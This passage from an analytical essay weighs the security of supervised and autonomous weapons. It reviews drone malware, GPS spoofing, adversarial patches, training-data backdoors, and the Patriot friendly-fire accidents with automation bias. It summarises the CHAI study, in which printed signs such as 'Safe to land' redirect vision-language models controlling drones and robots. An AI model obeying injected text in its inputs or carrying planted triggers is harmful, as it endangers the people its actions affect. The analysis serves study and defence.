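In 2011 malware (malicious software) got past part of this protection at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. Early press reports described a virus that recorded the pilots' keystrokes. *Combat drones' computer systems reportedly infected with virus* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) summarizes an article, based on unnamed sources, which reported that the virus had survived repeated attempts to remove it. The military's specialists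 reportedly did not know how far it had spread or whether anyone had introduced it on purpose.

The Air Force gave a milder account. According to Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), its cyber unit detected the malware on 15 September on portable hard drives that staff were allowed to use to move information between systems. The malware was a common type that steals login details, and it did not record keystrokes. It had infected computers on a stand-alone support network that was part of the ground control system but separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft. Dark Reading's *Officials say online credential-stealing malware was isolated to mission support systems* reports that an official told the Associated Press criminals used this type to steal passwords for gambling and gaming sites. General Robert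 Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus* that the malware had come "from the wild", probably when someone changed a hard drive.

The Air Force had an interest in reassuring the public, and Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011) points out that the Air Force's announcement did not say whether anyone had removed the malware. But even the unnamed source whom Reuters quoted at the time said missions overseas had continued unaffected. Both accounts report that malware reached computers supporting armed drones, and neither describes anyone taking control of a drone.

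According to the Air Force, people carried the malware on approved drives into a network with no outside connection. Nobody had aimed it at the base, so a determined attacker could hope to do at least as well. The malware apparently did not cross from the support network to the flight controls. The Creech case therefore suggests that isolating a control station does not keep everything out, but that dividing it internally can keep an infection away from the weapons.

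### Stolen credentials and deceived operators

Malware that steals passwords would matter much more on the computers that control a weapon, because an intruder who logs in as the operator can read the reports and send commands. The weapon cannot detect the intruder even if the data link is authenticated, since the commands come from the right station with the right codes. To make a stolen password insufficient, the station can also require a physical key that the operator carries, and can require a second person to confirm a change to the target list. These checks take time, so they suit changes to the mission better than a stop command that has to take effect within seconds.

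An attacker may be able to deceive the operator rather than impersonate them. Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* describes attacks that change people's behaviour so that they cause the damage themselves, and distinguishes these from phishing, which uses fake messages to get people to reveal information. If an enemy convinces a drone's operator that friendly troops have entered the search area, the operator may send a genuine command to call off a legitimate attack. A false report that everyone has left a village could persuade the operator to allow an attack that should be stopped.

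Encryption and authentication cannot catch this kind of deception, since nobody has forged anything on the data link. The operator needs a second source of information that the enemy does not control, and enough time to consult it. A fully autonomous weapon has no operator to deceive during the attack, but the enemy can still deceive its mission planners before launch, and they cannot correct the weapon if they discover the mistake after launch.

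### How much a takeover costs

In the earlier example, ten faulty launchers fired 30 missiles at wrong targets when each had an alert operator and 160 when nobody could stop them. Suppose these are the totals for a year of ordinary faults.

An enemy who takes over the link also controls the stop command, so each takeover adds all 16 missiles to the supervised total. Eight takeovers a year would raise that total to 158, and a ninth would make supervision the worse choice.

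The example doesn't account for an attacker aiming the missiles where they would do the most harm, which makes a takeover worse than a fault. But it also favors the autonomous launchers too much by assuming that nobody ever compromises them. The result depends mostly on how often an enemy can take over a well-protected link, and the cases above don't show how often that happens. The Predator intercepts exploited an unencrypted link, and the infection at Creech did not reach the flight controls.

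The risk also depends on which commands the weapon accepts. If it accepts only an order to stop, an adversary could use a forged command to halt an attack but not to start one.

### Armies are adding links

Armies in the war in Ukraine have been adding links to their drones, despite strong reasons to worry about attacks on those links. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* (2026) describes a review of about 30 drones from the conflict by the telecommunications security company Enea. Reports of Russian long-range drones with mobile-phone modems date from late 2023. At first the modems only sent back the drone's position, which showed the operators where the defenders had brought it down. By early 2024 such drones were sending video, and later that year some Russian FPV-type drones were also receiving commands over mobile networks. Ukraine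 used mobile networks for reports and instructions in June 2025, when it attacked five airfields inside Russia with more than 100 drones.

A drone that uses a mobile network in enemy territory depends on equipment that the enemy can inspect or switch off. Encryption can hide the content of its messages, but the network still has to detect that a device is there. Russia and Ukraine both evidently thought the link was worth that exposure. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, October 2026) describes Russian long-range attack drones over Kyiv that carry cameras and use mesh networks, in which each drone can relay messages for the others.

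Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so an enemy has no radio signal to intercept or imitate. They now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. A cable suits a short flight much better than a patrol of several hours over a wide area, but it shows that an army can protect the control link without giving up human control.

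Most of these drones have pilots, so they are not supervised weapons in the strict sense. Armies may also value live video mainly because it helps them hit more targets. Their choices show that they find the links useful enough to accept the risk, but don't show that the links make their weapons more secure.

### What remains after the link is gone

The physicist Mark Gubrud rejected Foust's argument in the month it appeared. In *A meme is born*, Gubrud (2013) predicted that the idea "autonomous = secure" would persist in the debate and called the evidence for it "pseudo-evidence". The main difficulty with the argument is that an autonomous drone would still run on "operator inputs customized for every mission", as Business Insider's own summary says. Somebody has to prepare those inputs on a computer and load them into the weapon, so an enemy could alter them on the ground without having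 to reach the weapon in the air.

Weapons also have connections that are easy to overlook. van de Pol (2021), in *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, notes that even a weapon with no connection to an untrusted network may have radios, radars and maintenance ports that an attacker could exploit. Olejnik, in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, sees isolation as more protective, citing a French military academy's report that attacks on weapons are hard to prepare because designers give them very few points of access and use unusual technologies. But he warns that attackers can get around isolation and that suppliers may deliver parts with malicious elements already inside. He adds that American defence officials have disclosed cybersecurity risks in a guided missile and in the B-2 bomber, which has its crew on board.

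Removing the link can increase what an enemy learns from a lost weapon, because software that could otherwise stay at the control station has to travel with it. In August 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered a computer module from the wreckage of such a drone. The module's object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. An enemy can study such code to look for objects that the drone would overlook or misidentify. The exposure was partly avoidable, like that of the Predator's unprotected video, because the makers could have encrypted the code.

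In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research in 2017, Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was working correctly and that nobody had compromised it. The longer it stays out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find a weakness and use it undetected. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws go unrepaired for ten months on average, and mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in many of the world's computers that went undiscovered for almost two and a half years.

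Suppose engineers find a serious flaw while a hundred such weapons are on patrol. Vignard asks whether they could repair the software remotely, recall the weapons or at least shut them down. Each remedy needs a link over which the weapons will accept commands. Without one, the operators could only wait for the weapons to return or run out of fuel.

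## Attacks that work without a data link

A weapon that receives no commands still has to locate itself and interpret its camera images, and it still runs software that people wrote, trained and loaded. An enemy can therefore attack it without using a data link, by sending false navigation signals, marking objects so that the classifier mislabels them, corrupting training data or parts before delivery, or exploiting any predictable behaviour.

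These attacks threaten both supervised and fully autonomous weapons, but a supervisor is more likely to catch some kinds than others.

### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and speed from the timing of faint radio signals. Civil GPS signals have traditionally carried no proof of their origin, so a receiver may accept an imitation from a nearby transmitter.

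In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas used this weakness to take over a small drone in flight. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe the test, which they carried out at White Sands Missile Range at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target, an unmodified drone about 1.5 metres long and typical of those that police used, hovered about 18 metres above the ground. A transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away sent signals that matched the real ones so closely that the drone's receiver switched to them without any obvious sign of an attack. When the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, its autopilot corrected by flying down.

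The drone took its height from an altimeter rather than from GPS. But its software combined the altimeter's readings with the vertical speed from GPS, and the false speed was enough to make its height estimate wrong. A second sensor gives much less protection if the software blends the two readings instead of checking whether they agree.

The team's equipment captured every civil GPS receiver they tried it on. Steering the aircraft precisely was much harder, because the attackers had to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot would react. An enemy could therefore send an armed drone astray far more easily than direct it at a particular building.

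The test is weaker evidence about military weapons, which can use encrypted signals that Shepard and colleagues considered extremely difficult to imitate. A weapon might still be vulnerable if it switches to civil signals when an enemy jams the encrypted ones. Some experts have suggested that Iran captured the RQ-170 this way.

Even a slow drift in a weapon's calculated position could defeat a limit on where it may attack. If false signals shift a drone's calculated position by half a metre every second, the error reaches 600 metres after 20 minutes. The drone might then attack a lorry outside the permitted area while applying its rules correctly.

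The map would probably not show a supervisor that the drone's position is wrong, because the control station draws the map from the drone's own reports. The camera might show a river that should be somewhere else, or a friendly radar might track the drone in a different place. But the operator has to compare these sources with the map to notice the error, and may not do so while busy watching for targets. A person who approves each target of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same problem, since the target may look right but be in the wrong place.

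Software may detect spoofing better than a person. Shepard and colleagues recommended that larger civil drones have navigation systems that can resist or detect spoofing, and a backup way to navigate, but warned that no defence was foolproof. A fully autonomous weapon can have the same protection.

### Markings that fool a classifier

Classifiers make some mistakes that people would not, and researchers have learned to cause them deliberately. They calculate a pattern, called an adversarial patch, that lowers the classifier's score for an object, then print it and put it on or near the object.

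Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on three real cars. They placed an A0-sized sheet on a car's roof, or long strips on the ground around it, and filmed from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. The roof sheets reduced the detection software's confidence that it was seeing an object to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. The strips had worked best in simulation, but in the real world they were generally less effective than the roof sheets.

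These figures do not show how many cars the software missed. A car whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 might still count as detected. Woo and Lee also knew everything about the older program they attacked. An enemy would first have to obtain a weapon's software, perhaps from a wreck.

Part of the effect may come just from covering the roof. In Woo and Lee's simulations, a random pattern in the same place cut confidence by 29 percent, compared with 73 percent for the calculated pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a much smaller advantage for calculated patterns. They simulated roof stickers against four detection programs, and the calculated sticker beat an ordinary one of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points.

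The stickers worked better against some programs that outline vehicles pixel by pixel, but the success rate against one of these fell from 69 percent at altitudes of 19–30 metres to 4 percent at 50–63 metres. From higher up, each camera pixel covers more of the sticker and blurs its detail. The pattern was 256 dots wide and 2 metres across, so each dot was about 8 millimetres wide. If a pixel covers 56 millimetres, about seven dots in a row merge into one.

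Shrestha and colleagues also printed a sticker and photographed two model vehicles with and without it, in 24 pairs of pictures. They detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate that the simulations had predicted. The results were compatible with any rate up to 13.3 percent.

An enemy can rarely know exactly what picture a drone will take, so a sticker has to work on many vehicles and from many angles, which weakens it. When the researchers fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 simulated pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded, but a single sticker for general use succeeded on only 10 of the same pictures.

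A supervisor may see through this kind of marking, since a lorry with a strange sticker on its roof still looks like a lorry to a person. However, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing meant to deceive people as well as software. In digital tests, it hid the wearer 93 percent of the time from the program it was designed against, and between 40 and 96 percent of the time from seven others. They also used a drone to film a person wearing a printed version. But their evidence that the clothing would deceive people was a measurement of how well its colours matched the surroundings, and they did not report asking anyone to find the wearer.

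These patterns are designed to hide a target, so even a supervisor who sees it may be unable to help. If a supervised drone overlooks a missile launcher, the operator may spot it in the video, but a stop command cannot make the drone attack. Supervision is more useful against markings that make a harmless object look like a target.

### Signs that a drone can read

Written words can cause that kind of error in a drone that uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested an aerial tracking system meant to find a Santa Cruz police patrol car. When they edited a picture to put the force's name on a civilian car, the system picked out that car. On their main set of test pictures, such attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

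They also simulated a drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one with debris on it for an emergency landing. It always chose the clear roof until they put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other. The drone then went to the one with debris in 92 percent of runs.

The study's only physical test used a small robot car. Printed signs raised the rate at which GPT-4o generated commands to keep driving towards an obstacle from 4 percent to between 88 and 93 percent. For another model, InternVL, the rate rose from 17 percent to between 42 and 54 percent. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision, but its command still followed the sign.

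Simple signs often failed, and Burbano and colleagues used software to search for versions that worked. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's standing instructions, which an army would try to keep secret. Newer models may respond differently, and a weapon can choose targets without a vision-language model.

A person watching the video could read the sign and see the debris. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a software defence that makes a similar comparison, checking the words on a sign against the rest of the picture. In a simulated drone landing, it classified a sign as misleading because there were people on the roof, and selected a safe site. Making a model ignore all writing would be simpler, but the model would then ignore accurate signs too. In one of the driving examples, an unprotected model chose to drive on despite a "Road Closed"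 sign.

None of these experiments attacked a weapon. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, acknowledges that such attacks on military AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks remain largely unknown. It set up a programme called SABER to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. AFCEA reports that the plan begins with four months of preparation, then nine months with four exercises and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. In February 2026, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the defence company BAE Systems. No results appear to be public yet.

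A military drone may be harder to fool than the systems in these experiments because it can carry several kinds of sensor. A printed pattern that deceives an ordinary camera may have no effect on a thermal one. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) therefore tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on multiple sensors. An enemy may also combine several kinds of attack, and SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how combined attacks could cause harm on a battlefield.

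### Corruption before delivery

An enemy can give a classifier a hidden trigger by planting examples in its training data. The classifier then works normally until the marking the enemy chose appears.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a trigger that makes a classifier fail, because the testers do not know what to look for. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures, none of which contains the trigger. Its measured accuracy is 99 percent, but its accuracy in battle on objects with the trigger could be zero.

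No one knows how often corrupting training data would work against a real weapon. According to DARPA, research has confirmed that such attacks are a risk in theory, but researchers usually test them under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

Vignard points out that militaries adopt many civilian components and add military-grade security afterwards. Any of these components may contain an accidental flaw or a backdoor, which is a hidden way in left deliberately. She also cites Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who concluded after a 2014 review that nearly all the American weapon systems tested had significant vulnerabilities to cyberattack. These were conventional weapons, so his finding does not show that autonomous ones are worse.

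A supervisor cannot see a hidden trigger before it takes effect. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person may still refuse to approve the wrong target, but a supervised weapon may carry out its first wrong attack before anyone can react.

A supervisor's warning could still protect other units. If the same trigger would affect ten drones on different days, a supervisor who reports the first incident gives commanders a chance to ground the other nine. The report comes too late if the enemy triggers all ten at once. Using different software in different units would limit the spread, but Vignard warns that systems from different suppliers may interact in unforeseen ways.

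An attack may benefit the enemy even if a supervisor limits the damage. Vignard expects a military might stop using a whole class of weapons while investigators work out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack.

### Exploiting predictable behaviour

An enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can trick it into acting in a certain way without corrupting anything. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking. For example, an enemy could switch on decoy radar transmitters to use up munitions like the Harpy, or place a real radar beside a hospital. The seeker and software would work as designed, but the attack would still be a bad one.

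Vignard uses a case from online bookselling to illustrate how predictable programs can go wrong. Two sellers used automatic pricing programs that reacted to each other. Although neither program malfunctioned, together they raised the price of a biology textbook from its normal level of less than $40 to more than $23 million before someone noticed and intervened.

The price had risen by a factor of almost 600,000. If each round of reactions had raised the price by 25%, this would have taken about 60 rounds. At one round a day, a person would have had two months to notice. Two weapons that reacted to each other ten times a second would go through 60 rounds in six seconds.

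Vignard worries about a military equivalent, a "flash conflict", which could start by accident or be set off by an enemy. The bookselling case involved no attacker, so it shows how rules can cause escalation but not how easily an enemy could trigger it.

A supervisor may be good at spotting manipulation that unfolds slowly, because the clue is often outside the weapon's data. An officer may find it too convenient when a valuable radar suddenly appears in the middle of a city, much as five missiles seemed too few to Petrov. But the control station would give no warning, because nothing is technically wrong. An enemy can also study how operators usually respond and try to exploit their habits.

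### Distance and time

Vignard argues that a flaw shared by a whole class of weapons might go unnoticed for longer when operators are further away in space and time and interact with the weapons less.

Her point about long deployments applies more to a weapon that patrols for months than to a Harpy. An enemy who needs several weeks to find a flaw cannot find it during one flight, but could study a captured weapon and exploit the flaw in later ones. Supervising the flight would not prevent that, but someone would be more likely to notice the first attack and have the software repaired.

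Vignard also argues that supervisors may miss an attack because systems that learn can behave in surprising ways even when nothing is wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human". Operators who have grown used to such surprises lose one of the signs that a weapon is faulty or under attack. Vignard argues these points without measuring how often operators miss a compromise.

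### The routes compared

The table includes attacks on data links and operators for comparison, and assumes that anyone controlling the weapon does so remotely. "Reduced" means that an attack must also get past a person before the weapon does harm. The ratings are judgements. A weapon whose supervisor has very little time is protected hardly any better than a fully autonomous one.

| Attack route | Semi-autonomous | Supervised | Fully autonomous | Could a person catch it? |
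|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the data link or control station | Present | Present | Absent | Perhaps, but the stop command may no longer work |
| Deceiving the operator during the attack | Present | Present | Absent | Only with a source that the enemy does not control |
| False navigation signals | Present | Present | Present | Only by checking the map against the camera or another sensor |
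| Marking that hides a target | Reduced | Present | Present | Often, but a stop command cannot make the weapon attack |
| Marking or sign that makes a harmless object look like a target | Reduced | Reduced if there is time to stop the attack | Present | Often, if the operator sees the video and not just the label |
| Hidden trigger in the training data or a component | Reduced | Present for the first attack, perhaps reduced afterwards | Present | Not until it acts |
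| Exploiting predictable behaviour | Reduced | Reduced if there is time to stop the attack | Present | Sometimes, by using knowledge that the weapon lacks |

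## The case that supervisors rarely have real control

Critics of supervision argue that operators usually have too little time or information to step in, or trust the machine too much to do so. As a result, they say, the weapon usually does what it would have done unsupervised, even though an operator is present and the stop button works.

The United States has argued at UN talks that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot air-defence system, wrote in a paper quoted by Breaking Defense that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Much of the evidence comes from two Patriot accidents during the 2003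 invasion of Iraq.

### The Tornado

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the sky by radar, and its computer can label each one as friendly, unknown or hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the battery's two main firing modes. In automatic mode, the battery launches missiles at threats unless a person halts it, so it is a supervised weapon. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out the threats, but an operator has to order each launch.

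The first accident destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Scharre dates it to 24 March, but the British inquiry dates it to the early hours of 23 March, local time. The inquiry's findings, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), show how several safeguards failed in turn.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile like the HARM. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. A symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

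The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to Scharre, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so it could not fire without human approval. The operator accepted the computer's label and authorized the launch, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

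If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabeled the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

The crew also had little information to check the label against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. It called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon ran without a crew.

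The Tornado's crew died even though a person had to approve the shot. A supervisor would presumably have done no better.

### The Hornet

After the first accident, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April a battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, the false track probably came from electromagnetic interference, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars in a non-standard way.

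The operator, who did not know the track was false, raised the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, so this also authorized it to attack any threat it was tracking, and it fired. Scharre thinks the operator either did not know the battery's mode or forgot what "ready" would do.

The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet and killed its pilot. When Scharre wrote in 2016, Army investigators still did not know why. The missile's seeker may have locked on to the nearest aircraft.

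The new safety measures were supposed to put people firmly in control. They made the launch depend on a human action, but the person who acted apparently did not realize that doing so would fire a missile.

### Two of eleven engagements

These two engagements made up 18 percent of the 11 that the Patriots carried out during the invasion. A report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls that rate unacceptable. Because the rate was so high, the general in charge of the Army's air and missile defence centre requested a separate study of human performance.

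The rate is much lower when measured against all the friendly aircraft that the Patriots could have shot down. Scharre reports 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties (individual flights), although the U.S. Army counts only 54 batteries, 13 of them from allies. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for even a very rare failure to occur.

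Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriots might have been expected to counter, which works out to more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each attack. If, for illustration, the computer mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. A crew that trusted those warnings would be making a serious mistake, even though the computer correctly identified 99.99 percent of friendly sorties.

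The Army put much of the blame on training and habits. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". A later Army investigation criticized the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

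A rival explanation is that most of the problem arose before the crews received the systems. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces military accidents, including those of 2003, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. In another Patriot accident, the computer tracked missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the flaw and had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without a restart.

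The Tornado case fits this explanation fairly well. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the broad missile criteria, the IFF fault and aircraft route planning. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. A more sceptical operator might have saved the Tornado, but so might better equipment or a different route.

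These cases also can't show how often supervision works. When an operator correctly rejects a false warning, there is no wreckage to investigate.

### Preventing a second mistake

The accidents are compatible with Scharre's view of the operator as a fail-safe, since neither turned into a series of shootdowns. The Patriot mislabelled the Tornado because of criteria in its programming, so other batteries might have mislabelled other aircraft whose IFF had failed. The Army took its batteries off automatic firing before that happened.

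But this is better evidence for control by commanders than by supervisors, because the commanders had days to respond and the crew had a minute. The commanders' response also failed to prevent the second shootdown, though that shootdown had a different cause.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues divide the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The operator who approved the attack on the Tornado made an error of commission. Errors of omission are probably the greater danger with a supervised weapon, because it attacks unless its operator intervenes, and the operator has to notice the problem without an alert.

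More time does not necessarily remove the bias. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its local branches because it trusted a faulty accounting system. Its managers had far longer than a minute to decide, and substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

Distrusting an automated system can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has modes much like the Patriot's, but the Navy trains its crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

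Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the instructions described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

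Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it and learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

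This shows how often people deferred, not how often they were wrong to do so. Changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The participants were also poor at the task. With no time limit, they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent.

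Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and members of the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made hardly any difference to the public.

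Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. That conclusion looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds is not a rejection of advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The analysis covers 516 trials, which is close to that total.

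The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but the experiment could not establish that their training caused it. The cadets were students taking a survey, not a tired crew who thought a missile was about to hit them. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it provides little evidence about whether a supervisor would step in when a weapon gives no sign of trouble.

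Training can also make the bias worse, as it seems to have done with the Patriot crews, and so can a very accurate machine. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be less likely to catch the few mistakes that a better classifier still makes.

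### How many seconds the operator has

The time available in a close-in defence depends on how far away the radar detects a threat and how fast the threat is moving. If a radar detects a missile at distance D, the gun has to open fire by the time it reaches distance d, the missile flies at speed v, and the computer needs m seconds to track and label it, then:

operator's time = (D − d) / v − m

Suppose the gun has to open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away and the computer needs 5 seconds. The table shows how many seconds that leaves the operator. The numbers are invented for illustration.

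| Missile speed | Detected at 20 km | Detected at 8 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 55 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 600 metres per second | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 900 metres per second | 15 seconds | About 2 seconds |

Horowitz and Kahn gave their participants 7 or 10 seconds just to compare an aircraft's features with a guide. An operator who needs 2 seconds to notice a warning, 10 to check it and 3 to decide and press a button takes 15 seconds in total. That leaves time to spare only against the two slower missiles, and only if the radar detects them at 20 kilometres. If four missiles arrived together, even the best case of 55 seconds would give the operator less than 14 seconds for each.

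If the operator doesn't decide in time, a semi-autonomous gun doesn't fire, and the missile may hit the ship. A supervised gun fires anyway, even if the operator has doubts and is still checking, so deciding too slowly has the same effect as approving the attack.

The Patriot crew had a minute, slightly longer than the best case in the table, and it still wasn't enough. The crew had no good second source of information, so extra seconds would have helped mainly by giving the computer time to correct itself. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

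Commanders can create time pressure even when no missile is approaching. During the war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The West Point paper also discusses Lavender, a system Israel has used to help generate targets in Gaza. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

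### Prohibit, repair or remove

People who doubt that supervisors have real control disagree about what to do, but some favour a ban. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for one on lethal autonomous weapons, which he considers "morally repugnant". If supervision is often only nominal, a ban that exempted supervised weapons would miss many of the weapons that worry its supporters. Campaigners therefore want to require "meaningful human control", which is stricter than the American requirement that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

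Others propose ways to give supervisors real control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, and proposes certification before the government awards a contract. This would fit the Tornado case, since the crew could not have rewritten the missile criteria during the war. Kahn and colleagues (2024) recommend regular reviews of the policies governing a system's use and standards for what operators must understand about it.

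The opposite response is to remove the person. The argument is that if a supervisor changes little, a military accepts the delay and the exposed data link without getting much protection in return. The US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 leaves room for this, though the reasons it gives are the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI, and it does not claim that supervisors are useless. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document, a new chapter on the future of targeting says AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

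The doctrine also warns the military not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. It is hard to see how a supervisor could provide the oversight it calls for at the speeds it expects.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". These statements may not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about the future. But the official did not explain which decisions count as critical, and having a human in the loop did not stop the Patriot crew from attacking the Tornado.

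The Patriot accidents show that human supervision can fail to prevent mistaken shootdowns, but they are weak evidence for removing the supervisor. The computer had already labelled the Tornado as a missile, so in automatic mode the battery would presumably have fired anyway. A false missile detection by the computer also led to the loss of the Hornet. Of these three shootdowns, only the one by the Vincennes might have been avoided if the crew had followed the computer.

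## Can operators notice that a weapon is behaving wrongly?

To notice that a weapon is going wrong, operators have to compare its reports with what they expect it to do, such as the route it should follow, or with information that doesn't depend on the weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol on a screen and had almost nothing to check it against.

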